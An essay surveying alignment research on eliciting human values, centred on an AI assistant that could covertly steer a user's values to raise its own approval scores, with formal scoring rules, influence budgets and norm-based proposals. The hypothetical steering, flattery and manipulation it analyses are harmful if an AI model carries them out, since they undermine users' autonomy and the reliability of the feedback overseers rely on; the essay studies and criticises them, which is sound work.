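People reveal something about their values even when nobody asks about them. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) reports a study in which 20 people in their twenties spent about a month chatting with a friendly chatbot called Day, which had no instructions to look for values. They talked about work, food, games and worries, and each sent an average of 159 messages. They also filled in a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same items on that person's behalf, giving its reasons.

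The model's answers were within one point of the participants' own, on a six-point scale, 63.6% of the time, but two sets of random answers would be that close 44% of the time. Yun and colleagues single out public image and power over other people as the values the model misjudged most. It mistook private shame for concern about what others think, and curiosity about people for a wish to control them. Other errors came from gaps or chance remarks in the chats. The model gave one man a low score for caring about nature, although he gave himself the highest score. It also judged that another participant cared little about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab.

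Yun and colleagues then ran a blind comparison, which would also have been useful for the values cards. Each participant saw two charts, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one on the model's, and chose the one that better represented their values. Fifteen of the 20 chose their own, though some may have recognised their answers. In another test, participants rated unlabelled replies that the model had written in their name, on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6. For personal questions that the participants had supplied, replies based on their chats averaged 4.83 and replies from an invented opposite averaged 2.27. People clearly don't accept just any fluent imitation of themselves, but the chat-based replies also copied their writing style, which may explain part of the high rating.

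The five participants who preferred the model's chart had various reasons. One had misread some of the questions. Another thought that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale and that she would have answered more like the model if she had been bolder. In these cases, the chats may have corrected errors in the questionnaire answers.

One man's reaction is more worrying. He had given himself a five out of six for caring about his country's security and stability, and the model gave him a two because the subject hadn't come up in his chats. When he read its explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have realized that he had chosen five only because it sounded respectable. But many people who value their country's stability never mention it to a chatbot, so the model's reasoning was poor, and he seems to have accepted it anyway. If the researchers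 had then given him the questionnaire again, the model might have looked more accurate only because he had read its explanation.

### Noticing a value when something goes wrong

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 academics who used chatbots in their research to keep a diary of moments when a reply didn't fit the situation. In four workshops of about three hours, the participants then worked back from what had happened to why it bothered them and what value was at stake. The organisers gave them a definition of values but deliberately gave them no list to choose from.

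Arzberger and colleagues found that values seldom came up explicitly while people were using the chatbots, but became visible when something broke down or felt uncomfortable. For example, one participant asked for advice on handling distress in a mental health study, and the chatbot suggested that her design wouldn't reflect lived experience unless she included people in crisis. Another asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. John Dewey would have expected this finding, since he thought that people begin to judge their goals when habit fails them.

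Diaries have an advantage over interviews because they record people's discomfort before anyone asks about values. A researcher alarmed by the advice about people in crisis was reacting to a real case, and a later description of her value has to fit that reaction. But participants turned their complaints into values in the workshops, and they often found this difficult. Groups also negotiated which complaints belonged together, so the final wording wasn't always one person's own.

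The study is too small to show how common any of this is, and it doesn't provide a way to train a model. It explored ways for users to influence a chatbot as they use it, such as sliders for competing values or a map showing where its information comes from. Some participants didn't want to do this. One had no interest in learning tricks for writing better instructions, and others thought it reasonable to stop using the chatbot for certain tasks. Arzberger and colleagues therefore say that taking part should be optional and that developers remain responsible for the system's faults. But if taking part is optional, a developer who learns only from people willing to correct a chatbot will hear little from those who give up on it.

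### Eighty thousand interviews

Interviews with open questions used to be too expensive for very large samples, but a language model can hold thousands at once. In December 2025 Anthropic described an interviewer based on its model Claude that had questioned 1,250 professionals about using AI at work. In 2026 it reported on interviews in which about 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI. Both sets of interviews covered AI rather than people's values in general, and the second sample included only Claude users who volunteered.

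As with human interviewers, doing more interviews doesn't remove an influence that they all share. If opinion on a question is evenly split, a random sample of 500 people will usually come within about 4.4 percentage points of the true figure, and one of 81,000 within about a third of a point. If the interviewer's way of summing up moves 5 people in every 100 from one answer to the other, it will shift the result by five points in either sample, but the larger sample's small margin of error will make the result look far more accurate than it is. Researchers with 81,000 willing participants could easily test for this by randomly assigning a few thousand of them to a differently worded interviewer.

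### Why ask people at all?

Given these difficulties, a developer might prefer to stop asking people. Smart and colleagues describe a trend towards "alignment without humans", in which language models judge replies in place of people, or simulate people nobody has consulted. Some papers in their audit justify this by calling human raters slow, expensive or unreliable even about their own preferences.

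Sophie Bridgers and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, who study how people can supervise very capable AI systems, take the opposite view. They want AI to help people judge a system's behaviour, but they hold that human judgement has to remain part of the process. Applied to values, the argument is that a system is aligned with human values only if people would endorse what it does. Their endorsement is therefore part of the goal, and a developer can't replace it with another measurement just because it is steadier. An AI judge doesn't avoid the problem, because it learned what people value from human writing and ratings, and it may consistently repeat any errors in them.

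One objection is that a system may itself produce the endorsement it needs. A chatbot that talks people into a value and then acts on it will have their approval, and so will one that writes flattering cards. The argument still holds if endorsement is necessary but not sufficient. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even though the patient may have misunderstood the operation. That consent doesn't show that the operation was a good idea, and it counts for little if the surgeon misled the patient to get it.

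On this reading, a developer should pay special attention when people withhold their approval. Experiments on choice blindness show that agreement is easy to produce, so a person who objects after several friendly invitations to agree gives relatively good evidence of what she cares about. People also need to judge the system's actual behavior. The participants in Moral Graph Elicitation approved of cards and a graph, but the researchers had not yet trained a model on that graph, so nobody could say whether the participants would have approved of the model's replies.

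The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card accepted it on one condition, withdrew her approval when the chatbot explained the condition away, and then repeated the condition. Her card should have included it, because it was probably the most reliable thing the interview revealed about her values. The condition may still be unacceptable as a rule for a chatbot that people of every faith use, and a developer could have good reasons to overrule it.

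## What should an AI system aim at if asking changes what people value?

A system that can change what people value can use that ability to win their approval. Suppose Maria plans visits to her mother with an AI assistant. It can suggest an album of family photographs, which gives them something true to talk about, or it can help Maria keep telling her mother that Maria's father is on his way home. Maria scores the album 6 out of 10 and the story 5, because the story calms her mother but is a lie. The assistant could also steer Maria over a few weeks by praising her tact and often asking about her mother's distress. She would then care less about honesty and give the story a 9, while the album stayed at 6.

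| | Score by her old values | Score by her new values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave her values alone and suggest the album | 6 | 6 |
| Steer her and suggest the story | 5 | 9 |

The assistant should leave Maria alone according to her old values, but steer her according to her new ones. More data wouldn't settle which values to use, because she reports her values correctly both times and the table already contains her reports. The assistant could weigh both sets of values. If the old values have weight w, steering scores 5w + 9(1 − w), which is higher than the 6 for leaving her alone whenever w is below 0.75. Equal weights therefore favour steering, but the scores don't establish that the weights should be equal, or that a point means the same to Maria before and after the change.

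A chatbot that interviewed Maria about her values could steer them just through its questions, even if nobody intended it to.

### Eight ways to keep score

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states this problem mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step, the system takes an action a, the world moves from state s to state s′, and the system receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The function R never changes. The paper replaces it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state", meaning her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges the system's actions. Each action can now change θ as well as s. A case is "normatively ambiguous", as Maria's is, if no way of acting is best by every reward function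 the person could come to have.

The system still needs a single total to maximise, so its developers must decide which θ to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for this. The table applies them to Maria's two options. It assumes that her values would have stayed the same without the assistant, and that steering carries no penalty but takes effect only later.

| Rule | Which values do the scoring | What the assistant does |
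| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Those she has at each step | Steers her |
| Final | Those she has at the end | Steers her |
| Initial | Those she had at the start | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each step, but the assistant may not alter how they develop | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic | Those she has now, counting only the next step | Leaves her alone |
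| Privileged | One set that the developers consider correct | Depends on the set they pick |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could have, each of which must do at least as well as if the assistant did nothing | Depends on what doing nothing is worth |

Several of these rules protect Maria but fail in other cases. In one of the paper's examples, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. He gives the system 10 points for each step it leaves him alone and −100 for each step it shows him one. Once he believes them, he gives 100 points for each step of conspiracy theories and −100 for each step he is left alone. Under the real-time rule, two steps of conspiracy theories total 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, but three steps total 100, compared with 30. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, and under the final rule, planning one step ahead is enough.

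The initial rule protects Bob only if developers learn his values before he becomes a believer. If they learn them afterwards and he later loses interest, the system will push him back towards his former beliefs. The rule can also lead a system to change people. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that scores outcomes by that ambition will encourage him until he becomes a poet and is miserable. The myopic rule fails when influencing people raises the system's score immediately, as clickbait does.

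ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is the most cautious rule that still allows some influence. It also discards any option that another option beats by one set of values and at least matches by all the others. If Maria would have used the album without the assistant's help, steering fails the test, because 5 is less than 6. But if doing nothing is worth 4 by both sets of values, the album and the story both pass, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. Carroll and colleagues worry more that when the sets of values disagree as sharply as Bob's do, the rule may leave the system no option except doing nothing.

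Developers already follow some of these rules, usually without saying so. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time rule. Ordinary chatbot training resembles the final rule, because raters judge a reply after reading it, so flattery or an authoritative tone can raise its score.

Carroll and colleagues' strongest argument against a universal rule is a second story with the same numbers as Bob's. When Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. After exercising, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, and no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. A critic can fairly answer that the numbers leave out what matters, such as whether Bob was misled. Carroll and colleagues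 accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice.

### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to say what kinds of influence are acceptable. They start from three axioms about preferences, a word they use broadly enough to include values. Preferences come in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values. They change over time, and people construct them through interaction, including interaction with AI systems. Kanwal and Tran conclude that a system can't avoid influencing people, so developers should govern how it does so. The system would try to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five conditions:

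- Inner coherence: it should not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back with the preferences she has at the end, she should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence: her preferences should not move too far from where they would have been under some other policy, which serves as a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the system should not, on average, increase the factual errors that shape her preferences.
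- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The steering of Maria satisfies more of these than one would hope. She endorses the result, since she now gives the story a 9. Her honesty no longer competes so strongly with her wish to comfort her mother, so her preferences are more coherent. The assistant need not have told her anything false, because the choice and order of accurate remarks can be enough to change a verdict. Empowerment might restrain the assistant while it is unsure of her values, but most of the work falls to bounded influence. For that condition, Kanwal and Tran propose adding up a gap at every step:

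total influence = sum over t of d(average preferences with the system at t, average preferences under the baseline at t)

Here d is some measure of distance. The total must stay within a budget, and a separate cap limits the gap at any one step. If we measure the gap by Maria's score for the story, a cap of 3 points rules out the steering, because her score rises by 4. But a useful lesson that stays with Maria could use up far more of the budget than a short manipulation, because the total grows every week the change lasts. A half-point change that lasts fifty weeks uses up 25 points, while a two-point change that wears off after a week uses up 2.

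The right baseline also depends on the case. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. That baseline would have counted any help that changed Vasanti's view of her marriage as influence to limit.

Someone must choose the baseline, the budget and the measure of distance, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their conditions are normative choices and not uniquely correct. If the public makes these choices, researchers will have to ask people how much influence they accept, and the wording may affect the answers. Asking early would let Maria set a limit before the assistant has had any chance to change her, but she might later want to lift it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse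 any future request for unhealthy food, then asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant again has to choose between her old and new values to decide whether Alice's limit still holds.

### What a good assistant would do

A human helper who wore down Maria's honesty to make her easier to please would be doing the job badly, even if Maria ended up delighted. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues for holding AI systems to standards of this kind. It criticises what it calls the preferentist approach, which assumes that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and that a rational AI system should maximise expected utility, the average value of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Under this approach, alignment means satisfying one person's preferences, or the combined preferences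 of many.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to each part of this. A single utility score ranks every pair of options, so it can't represent someone who finds neither option better but doesn't find them equally good either, as in Ruth Chang's hard choices. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so an AI system should treat preferences as evidence of what people value rather than as its target. A score may still work well enough for tasks like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price.

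They also reinterpret how developers train chatbots. Raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than saying what they would want for themselves. On this reading, developers already teach a system the standards of a role, although they describe the process as learning people's preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems aim explicitly at those standards, which everyone affected would negotiate. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the norms of good assistance. They suggest that a good assistant is unsure what a person prefers and doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It respects the values behind her requests, lets those values develop without manipulating her, and may refuse to harm other people on her behalf. Maria's assistant could remind her of her mother's distress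 and of the wait at the door, and then leave the decision to her. It would reject the steering without first working out whether the story deserves a 5 or a 9. The constrained real-time rule would also forbid the steering, but it would forbid the reminders too if they changed how her values developed.

This works only if people can tell manipulation from acceptable help, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that the line is hard to draw. If researchers ask people to draw it, they are eliciting values again. People will probably say no more often to "Should an assistant try to change your mind for your own good?" than to "Should an assistant help you notice what you have missed?", although both could describe the same conversation. People who have used a persuasive assistant for years may also have come to see its behavior as normal.

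Still, asking about norms has some advantages over asking about each person's preferences. There are far fewer norms to ask about, and people can argue about them in public before the system goes into use. Maria could also judge a rule against covert steering without knowing what she should tell her mother.

People may fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use the norms people would hypothetically agree on, and that groups could run separate systems where this does little harm to others. Hypothetical agreement raises the same difficulties as ideal reflection, since different ways of imagining the negotiation may lead to different norms. Separate systems would work if the matter affected only Maria, but her assistant's advice also affects her mother, who can't take part in any negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people will agree on norms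 more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. That is plausible for a rule against covert manipulation, but less so for a rule about comforting lies.

### Recording the reasons behind a preference

Even with a norm for how to treat Maria, an assistant still needs some record of what she values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual records contain too little information. A ranking might show that Maria now prefers the story to the album, but not whether she found a reason to prefer it or was worn down. A written principle such as "be kind" names a value without explaining how it applies or what to do when it conflicts with honesty.

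One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which would record why something matters to a person and how it relates to her other values. These models would also limit what counts as a value. Developers could exclude things people want only as a means to something else, require a connection to how people live, or check whether a value holds up from several points of view. They could also accept a new value only if it improves on the old one, for instance by correcting an error or omission.

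Suppose Maria started to favour the story because she realised that her mother forgets the news but stays frightened for hours. That change passes the test of improvement because it corrects an important omission in her old view. It would fail if she had changed only because the assistant kept calling her tactful, since that would not correct anything. Both histories can produce a 5 followed by a 9, so a model that records reasons can distinguish cases that all eight scoring rules treat identically.

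But somebody has to find out which history is true, and a detailed record of Maria's reason doesn't show where it came from, because she may sincerely give the better reason in either case. People readily explain answers they never gave, and a language model can make many changes of mind sound wise. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that, after a long conversation with a model, it is hard to tell what a user would have said unprompted from what the model suggested and the user accepted.

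They say the project needs ways of eliciting values and norms, so they don't claim to avoid asking people. They also argue that even a neutral-looking survey of preferences relies on a theory of value, because a researcher has to choose from endless possible comparisons. To learn whether someone values integrity, for example, the researcher must already know that a choice between truth and kindness would be revealing. This is a good point, but it also applies to thick models. A theory that sets aside ideology, as Moral Graph Elicitation does, partly determines which values people can turn out to have.

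Edelman and colleagues want to apply these models to institutions as well as to AI systems, which is why they call the project "full-stack". They describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement in a recommender system, daily active users in the company's reports and revenue in the market. Maria's assistant could have an excellent record of her values and still steer her if its maker earned more when she used it longer. In comparing approaches, they call thick models "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. Kanwal and Tran complain that the paper describes what a coherent system should look like without explaining how to train one.

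### Could the target be fixed after all?

Someone who holds the retrieval view can reject the premise that Maria's values changed. Perhaps the steering affected only her answers, and the assistant just doesn't know which answer was right. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also worked on the paper about changing rewards, proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI systems should try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are. A system built this way has a reason to ask questions and to let people correct it.

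Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that Maria's real score for the story is 9 and an 80% chance that it is 5. The story's expected score is 5.8, so the assistant suggests the album. The story would be the better suggestion only if the chance of a 9 were above 25%. Maria then says "9". People whose real score is 9 always say so, but some people whose real score is 5 also say "9".

| | People with a real score of 5 who say "9" | Chance that Maria's real score is 9 | Expected score for the story |
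| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked without steering | 10% | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71% | 7.9 |
| Asked after steering | 80% | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 24% | 5.95 |

If the assistant asked Maria a fair question, it should switch to the story, but if it steered her, it should discount her answer and keep to the album. An assistant that knows how strongly it influences people therefore can't justify the story by talking Maria into liking it. This answers the original problem well without a rule for choosing between old and new values.

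However, the assistant needs an accurate estimate of its own influence. If it steered Maria but used the 10% figure, it would treat her answer as good evidence and suggest the story. Conversations with AI systems can shift people's opinions, though not necessarily their values, so developers can't safely assume that a chatbot barely affects the answers it collects.

The reply also requires Maria to have a real score. Carroll and colleagues doubt that people have a single true reward function. Even if they do, developers could recover it only by correcting for every bias in people's answers, which nobody has a general method for, or by putting people in conditions where they would answer without bias, which is out of reach. This objection is mainly about whether developers can find the target, since a value can exist even if nobody can measure it.

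Whether the target exists probably depends on how precise it has to be. People's broad priorities are often stable for years, so an assistant could reasonably treat Maria's concern for her mother as fixed and try to learn more about it. The exact weight she gives to honesty is much less likely to be fixed. If the steering really changed that weight, a perfect interview would produce a score of 5 beforehand and 9 afterwards. The assistant could be certain of both scores and still not know which one to aim at.
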